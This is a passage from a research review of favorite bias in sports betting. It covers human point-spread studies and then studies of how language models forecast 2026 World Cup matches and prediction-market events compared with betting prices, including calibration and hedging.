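Recent seasons suggest that the money still leans toward favorites, because bookmakers do worse when favorites do well. Fortune (2025) reported that an unusually good NFL season for favorites had hurt bookmakers, and that Vermont had cut its forecast of betting revenue by nearly $800,000. *Bettors benefit from 'customer-friendly' NFL season while chaos rules in CFB* (Purdum, 2025) reported that favorites had covered the spread in 83 of 162 games by mid-November of the next season, and that DraftKings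 blamed "customer-friendly" results for a fall in revenue. Betting on all 162 favorites against the spread would still have lost about 2% at the usual odds. Parlays probably account for much of the damage to bookmakers, because they pay many times the stake when several favorites win together.

### Answering an easier question

Betting records show that people lean toward favorites but not why. In *Intuitive Confidence*, the psychologists Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2006) propose that bettors first decide who will win, which is the easier question, and then consider the spread, which seldom changes their minds. Simmons and Nelson argue that because the first answer comes easily, bettors feel confident in it, and that this confidence leads them to choose the favorite over an equally good alternative.

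The theory predicts that people should lean less toward favorites when they are less sure who will win, even if the bet is the same. A press release, *Yale School of Management study explains why* (2006), summarizes the tests. The vast majority of predictions on Yahoo's fantasy sports site were on favorites, and experts also leaned toward them. The lean remained strong when the researchers raised the spreads, which made favorites worse bets. It weakened when people felt less certain that the favorite would win, and when the questionnaire was in a hard-to-read font.

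In the most informative experiment, participants set the point spreads themselves. Someone who expects the Patriots to win by 7 should be indifferent between the two sides at a spread of 7. But participants who were confident that the favorite would win tended to pick it even at the spread they had set, while those with little confidence had no consistent preference. Distrust of the bookmaker cannot explain this, because no bookmaker was involved.

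Walker, Turpin and colleagues repeated the test with unnamed teams. For *Intuition speed as a predictor of choice and confidence in point spread* (2019), they recruited 330 people online and kept the 248 who passed a short test on how spreads work. Each participant saw 11 NBA games from a pool of 44, with each team described only by its win-loss record and its average points scored and allowed. The researchers calculated each spread from the same figures. Participants picked the winner of the game and the winner against the spread on separate screens.

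Participants picked favorites against the spread 64.4% of the time. The teams had no names, so fame cannot be the cause. A preference for the stronger side is enough to produce the effect. Favorites covered in 26 of the 44 games, but participants picked those favorites no more often than the ones that failed to cover, which suggests they weren't choosing favorites because they had spotted good bets.

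Walker and colleagues also timed the answers. In games where people named the winner faster, more of them picked the favorite against the spread, as the theory predicts. This is only a correlation across 44 games, and the same link was not statistically significant within each person's answers.

Studies differ on whether a larger spread weakens the lean toward favorites. In the experiments, people picked favorites less often as the spread grew, whereas Paul and Weinbach found that the favorite's share of NBA bets rose with every extra point. In Levitt's contest, the favorite's share stayed between 59.5% and 61.5% at all spread sizes. Shank found in *NFL Betting Biases, Profitable Strategies, and the Wisdom of the Crowd* that NFL bettors were less likely to back the favorite at both small and large spreads.

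These results can coexist because a larger spread is harder for the favorite to cover, but it also goes with a more lopsided game, in which people are surer of the winner. Walker and colleagues estimated both effects. At a given level of confidence, each extra point of spread lowered the share of picks on the favorite by about 5 percentage points. At a given spread, each extra step of confidence on a nine-step scale raised that share by about 14 percentage points. The share can therefore rise or fall as the spread grows, depending on how quickly confidence grows with it.

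### Choosing a side and estimating the margin

If people choose favorites because they answer the wrong question, rewording the question might help. *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (Simmons, Nelson and colleagues, 2011) tested this over a whole NFL season in which fans bet more than $20,000. The spreads put favorites at a disadvantage. For example, suppose a fair spread is 7 points, the spread offered is 10, and final margins vary around 7 with a standard deviation of 13. The favorite then covers only about 41% of the time, so the underdog is the better bet.

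The fans still picked favorites more often than underdogs, even when they knew that the spreads were unfair to favorites. Averaging many opinions didn't help, because most people made the same mistake and so their mistakes didn't cancel out. When the crowd instead estimated the point difference, its predictions were unbiased and more accurate. In the example above, a crowd that expects the favorite to win by 7 has in effect chosen the underdog at a spread of 10.

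The contrast suggests that the fans did not greatly overrate favorites. They had a reasonable idea of the margin but didn't use it when they chose a side. In the talk summary *Elephants Weigh More Than…Elephants*, Simmons (2012) extends the idea beyond sport, arguing that people intuitively answer a qualitative question and therefore ignore the quantity. For example, people expect temperatures in Dallas to be above average in the coming summer, but they don't expect the same of the coming winter. They answer the easy question "Is Dallas hot in summer?" and overlook that the summer average already includes the heat.

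The fans' bias grew over the season, even as they gained experience. Simmons and colleagues suggest that the fans explained their successes and failures in ways that reinforced intuitive picks. A fan might credit a win to good judgment and blame a loss on bad luck. In Levitt's contest, however, the share of picks on favorites fell from 63.4% in the first half of the season to 56.3% in the second. The contest is weaker evidence about learning, because many entrants dropped out and those who were behind had a growing incentive to pick unpopular teams.

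Expertise in decision-making may not help much either. Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, a blog post by Joseph Simmons, describes a contest at the Wharton business school with 239 NFL predictions. All of Simmons's colleagues picked significantly more favorites than underdogs. Simmons won by following a statistical model that rates every team in points. If one team is 8.5 points better than average and its opponent is 8 points better, the expected margin on neutral ground is half a point, which is then compared with the spread to make the pick. Winning one season proves little about the model, but the method keeps the forecaster from simply picking the team more likely to win the game.

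Asking people for numbers doesn't always improve their judgment. In ten studies of sports games and other people's preferences, Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, asked people how likely every possible outcome was. This usually made them more overconfident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed. The order of questions can also matter. In nine studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, asked people whether their first estimate was too high or too low before they made a second. The question made people more likely to give a more extreme second estimate. The benefit in the football experiment may therefore be specific to asking for a single margin without first asking for a side.

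### Do popular teams get worse odds?

Fans might accept worse odds to bet on their own team, which would let bookmakers charge them more. Levitt cites a study of illegal bookmakers in New York, who gave worse odds to customers they knew would always bet on baseball's Yankees. But several studies of European soccer found the opposite. David Forrest and Robert Simmons (2008), in *Sentiment in the betting market on Spanish football*, examined more than 3,000 bets on Spain's top division and found better odds on the club with more fans. They found much the same in Scotland. Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch (2011), in *Sentimental Preferences and the Organizational Regime of Betting Markets*, found better odds on popular clubs in more than 16,000 English matches, with a larger effect at weekends, when fans have more time to bet.

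Competition could explain the difference. The New York bookmakers knew their customers and could quote each one a separate price, whereas an online bettor can quickly compare many bookmakers. Suppose a popular club has a 50% chance of winning. At decimal odds of 1.90, the bookmaker keeps an average of 5 cents of each dollar bet on the club, and at 1.95 it keeps 2.5 cents. The bookmaker earns more at 1.95 if the better odds more than double the amount fans bet.

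Other studies found no effect in either direction. Page (2009), in *Is there an optimistic bias on betting markets?*, found that bettors are too optimistic about the team they support, but that this doesn't affect the odds on British soccer teams. Flepp, Nüesch and Franck (2016), in *Does Bettor Sentiment Affect Bookmaker Pricing?*, looked at bets on whether a match would have more than 2.5 goals. In an average match, over 80% of the money was on "more", because cheering for goals is more fun, but the imbalance did not distort returns. They attribute this to how easily bettors can compare prices. Easy comparison can keep bookmakers from overcharging fans, but it doesn't determine whether fans get a discount.

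Popular soccer clubs also tend to be strong. If bookmakers offer generous odds on these clubs to attract fans, favorites will have better average returns than longshots even if nobody misjudges a longshot's chances. This could explain part of the favorite-longshot bias in soccer odds. For the same reason, a forecaster biased toward famous clubs might lose less money than one that avoids them, so betting returns are a poor measure of popularity bias.

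### Two hypotheses for language models

One hypothesis from the human studies is that a language model asked which side will beat the spread may in effect answer which team is better. A researcher could test for this substitution by holding a game fixed and changing only the spread. A model that uses the spread should switch to the underdog once the spread exceeds the margin it expects, while a model that substitutes will stay with the favorite at every plausible spread. Using unnamed teams, as Walker and colleagues did, would prevent the teams' fame from affecting the answer.

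The other hypothesis is that asking for a number reduces the error. A researcher could test this by asking a model for the expected margin in one conversation, without mentioning the spread, and asking it to pick a side against the spread in another. If the model picks the favorite at a spread of 10 but expects it to win by 7, the error comes from how it chooses, and comparing its own estimate with the spread would correct it. If the model expects the favorite to win by 12 in games where the average margin is 7, it overrates favorites, and asking for a number won't correct that.

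## Language models forecasting the 2026 World Cup

A language model can appear to forecast a past match well because its training data included the score. Asking it to imagine an earlier date does not reliably make it ignore later information. Forecasting matches before they are played avoids this problem. The 2026 World Cup had 104 matches between June 11 and July 19, and bookmakers offered odds on every one.

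Wang, Bian and colleagues collected every prediction before kickoff so that models with web search could not look up the score, and their briefings on the teams covered only finished matches. A model could still find betting odds online, and it can produce a good forecast by repeating them. The tournament is therefore a better test of forecasting without memorized results than of independent judgment.

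Ding and colleagues also covered all 104 matches, as did Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SoccerArena*. The three studies gave the models different information and asked for different answers:

| Study | Models | Information | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Bian and colleagues | 6 | Team briefings, a handicap, web search | One pick in each of seven betting markets |
| Ding and colleagues | 4 | Web search | Probabilities of a win, draw and loss, and a virtual bet |
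| Schröder and colleagues | 7 | Basic match details, with web search in half of the runs | Probabilities, expected goals and the likeliest score |

All three studies use the result after 90 minutes, so a knockout match that is level at that point counts as a draw, whoever goes through. All three also include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because the studies test overlapping models on the same matches, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent studies would be.

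### How often the models picked the favorite

Wang, Bian and colleagues ran their six models at the highest available reasoning setting. The briefings included world rankings, players' market values, recent results and injuries. Every prompt also stated the bookmaker's handicap, which identified the favorite.

The models picked the favorite in 89 to 94 of the 104 matches (85.6% to 90.4%). Most of their other picks were draws, between 8 and 14 per model, so no model can have picked an underdog to win more than seven times.

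These departures from the favorite made almost no difference to accuracy. The models averaged 63.9%, compared with 64.4% for always backing the favorite, a difference of about half a match. Claude did best with 66.3%, two more correct picks than always backing the favorite. In the round of 32, the models averaged 86.5%, while favorites won 81.2% of matches. In the round of 16, the models averaged only 52.1%, although favorites won six of the eight matches. Eight matches are too few to show that the models judge close contests badly.

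The market's favorite won 68.3% of the time in the data from Ding and colleagues and 63.5% of the time in Schröder and colleagues' comparison with the final odds before kickoff, a difference of about five matches. The studies used different odds, which can change which team counts as the favorite in a close match. They may also have recorded some results differently, because Wang, Bian and colleagues count 27 draws, while Schröder and colleagues report a draw rate of 27.9%, which implies 29. It is therefore safest to compare a model only with the market benchmark from its own study.

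### The handicap picks

For one of the seven questions in the study by Wang, Bian and colleagues, models predicted which side would win after the handicap, a kind of choice in which people lean toward favorites. The models were right 54.5% of the time on average (range 52.9% to 58.7%). Always picking the favored side would have been right in 56 of the 104 matches (53.8%).

Models with the same accuracy can differ in how often they took the favored side. Leaving refunds aside, a model that always took it would have been right 56 times. A model that took it in only 52 matches could also have been right 56 times, by winning 30 of those picks and 26 of the other 52. Wang, Bian and colleagues report the accuracy of the handicap picks but not the share that went to favorites, which would be the most direct test of favorite bias. Their project website shows the picks for each match, so readers could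 still calculate that share.

Even that count would be hard to compare with human choices. The prompt required all seven answers to fit a single predicted score. A model that predicts a 2–1 win for the favorite, for example, must take the favorite at a handicap of half a goal, predict a refund at one goal, and take the underdog at one and a half goals. The models predicted 2–1 most often, in 28% of their score picks, so the rule could have pushed many picks toward underdogs when handicaps were large. The rule also ties the choice of side to an estimate of the margin, and football fans who estimated margins did not lean toward favorites.

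In a cleaner version, the model would make only the handicap pick in one conversation, at odds that make the two sides equally attractive, and predict the score in another.

### Probabilities and prices

Probabilities can show a lean that picks conceal. Ding and colleagues put the same prompt to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok about 24 hours before each match, through the apps that ordinary customers use. They converted published odds to implied probabilities and scored the market as a fifth forecaster:

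| Forecaster | Top pick correct | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 66.4% | 0.4705 | 0.806 |
| ChatGPT | 68.3% | 0.4729 | 0.814 |
| Gemini | 65.4% | 0.4828 | 0.820 |
| Grok | 68.3% | 0.4706 | 0.803 |
| Market | 68.3% | 0.4688 | 0.807 |

No model had a better Brier score than the market over the whole tournament, but Claude and Grok came within 0.002. Both were slightly ahead of the market on log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely. Gemini had a slightly better Brier score than the market in the group stage (0.485 against 0.486), and the other three models did better than the market in the knockout rounds (0.425 to 0.429 against 0.431). These differences are too small to justify ranking the leading models above or below the market.

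All four models underrated favorites, in that their top picks won more often than the stated probabilities implied. The average gap between stated probability and win rate, measured within groups of similar forecasts, ran from 6.8 percentage points for Gemini to 11.6 for Claude. Claude's top picks won 66% of the time, so it must have given them an average probability of about 55%.

The apparent bias against favorites may reflect this tournament's results, because favorites also won more often than their market prices implied. Those priced at around 48% won 62% of the time, and those priced at around 62% won 78% of the time. Only the strongest favorites, priced at around 81%, won about as often as their prices implied. Any forecaster who followed the market would therefore have looked too cautious. With a few more upsets, the same forecasts could have looked well calibrated or even overconfident.

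Comparing the forecasts directly with the odds avoids this dependence on results. *wc2026 agents*, the dataset from the same study, lists each forecast next to the market's probabilities. In the first 18 matches, Claude gave the market's favorite an average probability of 58.9%, while the odds implied 60.3%. The largest gaps were for Türkiye against Australia (43% from Claude, 56% from the odds) and Scotland against Haiti (53% and 63%). Claude gave some other favorites a higher probability than the odds implied, including South Korea (43% and 37%).

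Claude picked the market's favorite in all 18 matches, but on average it gave these favorites slightly lower probabilities than their market prices implied, which is the opposite of a favorite bias. The sample is small and covers only one model.

### Do models neglect draws?

Wang, Bian and colleagues say their models predict draws too rarely, because the models picked between 8 and 14 draws when 27 occurred. A model that gave draws too little probability would give too much to a win for one side, usually the favorite. But the number of draws a model picks is a poor measure of the probability it gives them.

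A draw is rarely the most likely result of a match. The probabilities of the three results add up to 100%, so a draw can be the most likely only if its chance is above a third. If a draw has a 27% chance, the two teams share the other 73%, so at least one of them has a 36.5% or higher chance of winning. Over many such matches, a forecaster would get the most picks right by never picking a draw, even though more than a quarter of the matches end in one.

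Eight of the tournament's first 18 matches ended in draws. According to *wc2026 agents*, a draw was never the most likely result in Claude's forecasts or in the odds for those matches. The closest case was Ivory Coast against Ecuador, where the odds gave the draw 34% and Ecuador 39%. Counting only top picks would score all eight draws as misses for Claude and ignore the probability it gave to draws. Those probabilities add up to 4.1 expected draws over the 18 matches, as do the market's. Eight draws was unusually many, and the market's forecasts were no better than Claude's in this respect.

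The number of draws in the whole tournament was also consistent with the forecasts. The four models that Ding and colleagues tested gave draws an average probability of 22.7% to 23.8%, and the market gave them 22.9%. At the market's probability, 104 matches would produce about 24 draws on average, with a standard deviation of about four, so the actual total of 27 was within one standard deviation of the average. Schröder and colleagues found an average draw probability of 24.7% across their seven models. This was 3.2 points below the draw rate they recorded, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 12.5 points below to 4.9 points above.

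The models that Wang, Bian and colleagues tested may have picked too many draws to maximize their number of correct picks. One possible reason is that they also had to name an exact score. Suppose goals arrive at random, with the stronger team averaging 1.5 and the weaker team 1.1. The stronger team then has a 46% chance of winning, the weaker team has a 28% chance, and the chance of a draw is 26%. The most likely single score is still 1–1, at about 12%, because the stronger team's wins are spread over many scores. A model that starts from the most likely score would therefore pick a draw, even though a win for the stronger team is the most likely result.

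Schröder and colleagues tested the order of these steps with two prompts, one asking for the most likely score before the probabilities and the other asking for the probabilities first. With probabilities first, the share of predicted scores that were draws rose by 4.0 percentage points, but the average probability given to a draw fell by only 0.2 points. The order had no detectable effect on the Brier score, with a difference of 0.0008 and a confidence interval that includes zero.

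### What web search adds

The same experiment measured how much the models depend on current information. The seven models each forecast every match at three different times, with and without web search and with both prompts, for 8,736 forecasts in all. The prompts gave the teams, stage, kickoff time and venue but no rankings, injuries or odds, so a model without web search had to rely on what it had learned in training.

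A day before kickoff, the average Brier score was 0.535 without search and 0.512 with it, a difference of 0.023 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.040). Giving every result the same chance scores 0.667, so the models achieved about 85% of their improvement over that baseline without search. With search, forecasting two hours before kickoff instead of a day before improved the score by only 0.002.

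Part of the gain could come from reading the odds. With web search, the models' explanations mentioned betting markets 60 percentage points more often than without it. But mentions of recent form also rose by 68 points and mentions of injuries or lineups by 53, so the experiment doesn't show which information helped. A useful extension would let models search for team news while blocking pages that contain odds. Schröder and colleagues observed a search in only 84.5% of the forecasts where models were allowed to search, and in 48.4% for the model that searched least.

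With web search, two hours before kickoff, Gemini had a Brier score of 0.497, compared with 0.498 for the closing odds. The other six models scored between 0.500 and 0.529, and none of the seven was significantly better than the market. This agrees with Ding and colleagues' finding that the best models roughly match the odds. The market scored 0.498 in this study and 0.469 in theirs, a larger gap than the one between most models within either study, which is another reason not to compare raw scores across the two.

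*WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the similarly named one by Wang, Bian and colleagues, compared search with a prepared package of statistics, news and odds. Three models tested both ways had lower overall scores with search on the matches that both versions forecast. The overall score also covers lineups, goal times and other details, so it provides little evidence about how the models treat favorites. The lower scores are consistent with a gain from search in the other experiment, because a model that already has a good briefing has less to look up.

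### Picking the champion

Choosing a tournament winner gives fame more room to matter, because there are 48 candidates and even the best team will probably fail. Sports Illustrated's *Every Team’s Odds to Win the 2026 World Cup* (2026) listed odds a few days before the opening match. Below they appear as decimal odds, alongside the picks of ten assistants from Shianifar and Faiud (2026), in *AI World Cup 2026*:

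| Team | Decimal odds | One divided by the odds | Assistants picking this team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 5.50 | 18.2% | 1 |
| France | 5.70 | 17.5% | 3 |
| England | 7.50 | 13.3% | 0 |
| Brazil | 9.50 | 10.5% | 4 |
| Portugal | 10.00 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Argentina | 10.50 | 9.5% | 2 |

The percentages include the bookmaker's margin. They add up to more than 118% across all teams, so the implied probabilities for Spain and France are about 15% or less once the margin is removed. The New Arab's *2026 World Cup* (2026) reported nearly the same odds for both teams from the bookmaker DraftKings.

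Six of the ten assistants chose Brazil or Argentina rather than Spain, the betting favorite, although betting odds implied that each had only a little more than half of Spain's chance of winning. Popularity bias, here a preference for famous teams, could explain these choices, since Brazil has won more World Cups than any other country and Argentina was the reigning champion.

The evidence for that explanation is thin. Each assistant answered only once, and picking the champion was the last step in a complete set of predictions that began with the group matches. The rules recommended turning web search off, so some assistants may have relied on outdated information about the teams. Argentina had also just risen to first place in the world rankings, so an assistant could have chosen it without a bias toward fame.

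Other studies found different preferences. Schröder and colleagues collected four answers from each of seven models, and of the 28 answers, 18 named France and five named Spain. The two teams had almost the same odds, so France was a reasonable pick. The concentration on France is also weak evidence of the size of any lean, because a model that gives France 16% and Spain 15% must name France every time, just like a model that gives France 40%. Comparing the models' full probabilities with the odds would distinguish these cases. Three of the six models that Wang, Bian and colleagues tested named Spain, which won the tournament, but one tournament is not enough to show whose probabilities were better.

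The setup of a study can affect which semifinalists a model predicts. All 13 systems that Wang, Gui and colleagues tested named France, Spain, Brazil and Argentina. They left out England, which had the third-shortest odds to win the tournament and did reach the semifinals. When Wang, Bian and colleagues asked two of the same models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6, both named all four actual semifinalists. Wang, Gui and colleagues built the knockout bracket from each system's own predicted group results, which may have limited which teams could reach the semifinals together. Their results could also reflect a preference for Brazil's and Argentina's reputations, but a fixed preference for famous teams would have been more likely to appear in both studies.

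### Why the models agree

All six models in the study by Wang, Bian and colleagues picked the same result in 76% of matches. In the study by Ding and colleagues, all four models agreed in 92% of matches, and ChatGPT and Grok agreed in every match. In each of the eight matches where the four differed, one model disagreed with the other three, and the odds were close to even.

Wang, Bian and colleagues call this herding, since the models agree more often than they are right. But good forecasters would do the same. Forecasters who knew the exact chances would all pick the most likely result, and they would be wrong together about a third of the time.

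By a rough calculation, six models could agree almost as often as observed without copying one another. Suppose each picks the favorite in 88% of matches. If they departed from it independently and with the same chance in every match, all six would agree only about 46% of the time. But departures are more likely in close matches. If the favorite is so obvious in 70% of matches that every model picks it, and each model independently picks it 60% of the time in the rest, all six agree in roughly 71% of matches, not far below the observed 76%.

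Another possible cause is that the models copied betting odds. Every forecast Claude made for Ding and colleagues mentioned the betting market, as did 92% of ChatGPT's forecasts but only 12% of Gemini's. Gemini's probabilities still followed the odds closely, with a correlation of about 0.97. A model can use odds without mentioning them, so the written explanations cannot establish whether the models copied them.

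Runs without web search provide better evidence. Schröder and colleagues found no detectable difference between runs with and without search in how far apart the models' probabilities were for the same match. Across all conditions, the average correlation between two models was 0.94. The models probably agreed without search because they had learned much the same facts about the teams from overlapping training data. Those facts may include older odds and rankings, so the result shows only that the models did not need to copy current odds to make similar forecasts.

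Whatever its source, the similarity between the models' forecasts limits the benefit of combining them. A majority vote corrects mistakes only when the voters make different ones. Three forecasters who are each right 64% of the time on yes-or-no questions would reach about 70% by voting if their errors were independent, but would stay at 64% if they always gave the same answer. In the study by Wang, Bian and colleagues, a majority vote of the six models was right in 65.4% of matches, compared with their average of 63.9%. The vote did better than the average model on the handicap, 58.7% against 54.5%, but worse on whether a match would have more than 2.5 goals, 52.9% against 56.9%. Each figure has a standard error of almost five points, so neither difference is good evidence about voting.

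Averaging probabilities helped just as little. Schröder and colleagues averaged the forecasts of their seven models, which gave a Brier score 0.0047 better than the average model's. Three individual models still scored better than the combined forecast.

The models also sometimes agreed on forecasts that turned out to be wrong. All 28 answers that Schröder and colleagues collected named Portugal as the winner of its group, which Colombia won. All 13 systems in the study by Wang, Gui and colleagues predicted that Spain would beat Cape Verde by three or four goals, and the match ended 0–0. Picking Spain was sound, since the market had given it an 89% chance, and about one in nine such favorites should fail to win. But if the systems all drew on the same information, their agreement was no reason to raise Spain's chance above 89%. If the models shared a bias toward favorites, adding more models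 would not remove it, just as averaging football fans' picks against the spread did not remove the fans' bias.

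## Model probabilities compared with market prices across subjects

The World Cup studies cover one sport and one tournament. Yang and colleagues built Prophet Arena, a benchmark that compares language models with Kalshi prices on many kinds of events. Their results cover 1,367 events that ended before October 11, 2025, and 72,136 yes-or-no contracts on those events. Sports supplied 76% of the events, entertainment 8%, politics 7% and other subjects 9%. The models date from 2025 or earlier and are an older generation than those in the World Cup studies.

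The news summaries that all the models shared came from a search agent built on GPT-4o, which collected about ten sources per event. The prompt also included the latest Kalshi prices, with advice not to rely on market data alone. Yang and colleagues dropped forecasts from the last three hours before a result, when access to breaking news matters more than judgment. These are the scores for seven of the 23 model versions:

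| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Average payout per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.94 |
| o3 | 0.188 | 0.030 | $0.96 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.88 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 0.165 | $0.88 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.90 |

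Only GPT-5 had a better Brier score than the market, and its lead of 0.003 was smaller than the margin of error on either score (0.006). The best models were therefore about as accurate as the prices in their prompts.

Eighteen of the 23 model versions had a lower calibration error than the market. This error is the average gap between forecasts and actual frequencies within ten bands of similar forecasts. It ignores the direction of each gap, so it doesn't show whether prices were too extreme or too cautious. A forecaster can also score well by hedging completely. In an example from Yang and colleagues, two events have true chances of 90% and 10%. Alice forecasts 100% and 0%, and Bob forecasts 50% for both. On average, half of the events happen, so Bob's calibration error is zero, while Alice's is 0.10. But Alice's forecasts are far more useful, with a lower expected Brier score (0.10 against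 Bob's 0.25).

No model broke even, but the payouts are weak evidence of favorite bias, because the betting rule considers only whether a forecast is above or below the price. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and has a true chance of 60%. A forecaster who gives it 90% buys "yes" and gets back $1.20 per dollar on average. One who gives it 45% buys "no" and gets back only 80 cents, despite being closer to the truth. The market's own payout is even harder to interpret, because its forecast equals the price and the payout therefore depends on how the rule breaks ties.

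The mix of subjects affects the comparison with the market. In a subset of 152 events split equally among the four subject groups, GPT-5 scored 0.128 and the market 0.149, compared with 0.179 and 0.188 in the larger set from which the events came. A wider lead for GPT-5 outside sports would fit the evidence that sports prices are close to calibrated while political favorites are underpriced, but 152 events are too few to confirm this. Timing also matters. Several models beat the market when the result was far off, but they fell behind later because prices reflected late news faster.

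### Are models more cautious than prices?

Forecasts in Prophet Arena generally stayed close to the market prices in the prompt. Where they differed, the models were usually more cautious. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a near-certain probability, even when the market did. GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed prices more closely. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes forecast above the market when prices were 50 to 60 cents but was more cautious near the top of the scale. A favorite bias would instead produce forecasts above the price for strong favorites.

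This comparison includes only contracts that resolved "yes", so it is evidence that models were more cautious than the market about eventual winners, but not that they were too cautious. Suppose ten contracts cost 95 cents each and nine of them win. A model that gives all ten a 90% chance is perfectly calibrated, but a chart of the nine winners would show it below the price every time and leave out the loser, the one case where its lower forecast was more accurate than the price. The comparison also can't separate hedging toward 50% from a general lean toward "no", since either would lower the forecast for a 95-cent contract.

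Including market prices in the prompt also moves forecasts toward the market. In a test on 100 events, Yang and colleagues removed the prices, the news or both from the prompt. Average Brier scores were best when the prompt included both and worst when it included neither. Prices alone did almost as well as both, though with more variable results.

*AIA Forecaster* gives figures for a similar test. It used questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly publishes new yes-or-no questions drawn from prediction markets and from data series such as economic statistics. On the questions from prediction markets, the Brier scores were:

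| Forecast | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Model that ran its own searches | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| Market price alone | | 0.096 |

A model that saw the market price but could not search did worse than if it had simply repeated the price. With search, the model beat the price even without seeing it. But this set has only 76 questions, and their outcomes were already public when the models searched. The researchers restricted searches to earlier material but estimate that about 1.65% of search results still contained later information.

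The market price was more accurate than the full AIA system on MarketLiquid, a larger and harder set of 322 heavily traded contracts on politics, economics and technology, each forecast at five dates. The market scored 0.1106, the system 0.1258 and o3 0.1324 (lower is better). Whether a model or the market is more accurate therefore depends on the questions.

### Evidence for hedging and for overconfidence

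According to *AIA Forecaster*, language models hedge too much. For an event with a true chance of 85%, a model might give 60%. Even when the outcome is certain, it might give 95% on the grounds that unexpected things happen. The researchers think this probably comes from the stage of training in which human ratings shape a model's answers.

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, found the opposite problem, with models typically overconfident about events they considered likely. Lu tested 12 models on 464 questions that the forecasting site Metaculus had used in tournaments for bots in the second half of 2024. The models received news summaries and made five forecasts per question. GPT-4.1 was well calibrated up to about 70%, but events it gave higher probabilities happened much less often than it predicted. Events that Qwen3-32B considered nearly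 certain happened only about half the time. Below 10%, the models were reasonably well calibrated.

The same paper reports that expert forecasters were far more accurate than the models, but it compares the experts' median Brier score across questions (0.0225) with o3's mean (0.1352). A median of 0.0225, the score for giving 85% to an event that then happens, is compatible with very large errors on some questions. The experts' mean was 0.1573, slightly worse than o3's. They answered only 157 questions, whereas o3's mean covers 334, so these scores don't establish which was better.

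DeepSeek-R1 was also overconfident in a test in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025). Events it gave a 60% to 70% chance happened about half the time. A fifth of its forecasts fell in this range, and the results in the other ranges were consistent with good calibration.

Differences between models explain part of the conflict. In Lu's test, o3 was closer to perfect calibration than most models. In Prophet Arena, it had the smallest calibration error and DeepSeek-R1 had the largest. A newer or stronger model may therefore show little hedging or overconfidence. But differences between models can't explain why the same model hedges in one test and is overconfident in another.

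The prompt can have that effect. Lu also gave the models the same questions and news articles but asked them to write a scene set after the event, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss what happened. With this prompt, the two Claude Sonnet models gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. Accuracy fell too, with o3's Brier score rising from 0.135 to 0.199. Few people would forecast this way, but the experiment shows that a model's stated probability depends on the prompt.

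Training can push forecasts toward 50% or toward overconfidence. When Levy trained small models on the outcomes of past events, the models ended up answering 50% to every question. A single outcome is a noisy signal, since a good forecast of 20% looks bad whenever the event happens, and 50% is the safest answer for a model that learns nothing else. Levy later noted that the results predate a finding by Bereket and Leskovec that one step in this training method harms calibration. Bereket and Leskovec report that the method causes overconfidence when outcomes involve chance.

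*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares training with five scoring formulas, each of which gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating its true belief. Training on the Brier score produced the best Brier score, but training on the logarithmic score (log loss) produced the smallest calibration error.

The mix of questions could also matter. Prophet Arena supplies prices that keep forecasts from straying far, while Lu's models had to estimate probabilities from news alone. A direct test would ask the same models the same questions with and without prices, then fit a calibration slope to each set of forecasts.

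### Stretching forecasts away from 50%

If a model hedges consistently, researchers can fit the calibration equation to its past forecasts and use it to correct new ones, a procedure called Platt scaling. With an intercept of zero and a slope above 1, the correction multiplies the log-odds by the slope, which moves forecasts further from 50%.

A correction with a slope of √3, or about 1.73, multiplies a forecast's log-odds by that number. A 70% forecast has log-odds of 0.847, which the correction raises to 1.468, or a probability of 81%. Similarly, 30% becomes 19% and 95% becomes 99.4%. The correction improves the expected Brier score by about 0.013 if events with a 70% forecast happen 81% of the time, and worsens it by the same amount if they happen 70% of the time.

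*AIA Forecaster* reports that stretching improved its forecasts and that rewording the prompt did little to reduce hedging. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a later paper involving the same laboratory, found that stretching by √3 made forecasts worse. It tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026, and stretching raised the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. A correction that helps one system can therefore harm another, though GPT-5.1 may still hedge, since a smaller stretch might have improved its forecasts.

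One possible reason is that the AIA system combines several forecasts, while Yuan and colleagues stretched single ones. Suppose an event starts at even odds and two runs each find a different piece of evidence that raises its chance to 70%. If the evidence is independent, the two pieces together justify 84%, because the odds multiply (7/3 × 7/3 is about 5.4 to 1), but the average of the two forecasts is still 70%. Combined forecasts can therefore need stretching even when each forecast is well calibrated. GPT-5.1 was also prompted to be well calibrated and warned that scoring would penalize overconfidence, which could have contributed.

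A single correction may also fit some questions better than others. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a version of Platt scaling for ForecastBench with one slope for all questions and a separate offset for each of the benchmark's nine sources. The offset moves all forecasts for a source up or down, which helps if a model's forecasts are too high on, say, economic data but not on prediction-market questions. According to the paper, its tests of calibration on past data may be optimistic because other forecasts of the same question could remain in the data used to fit the correction.

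### Overrating longshots or leaning toward "yes"?

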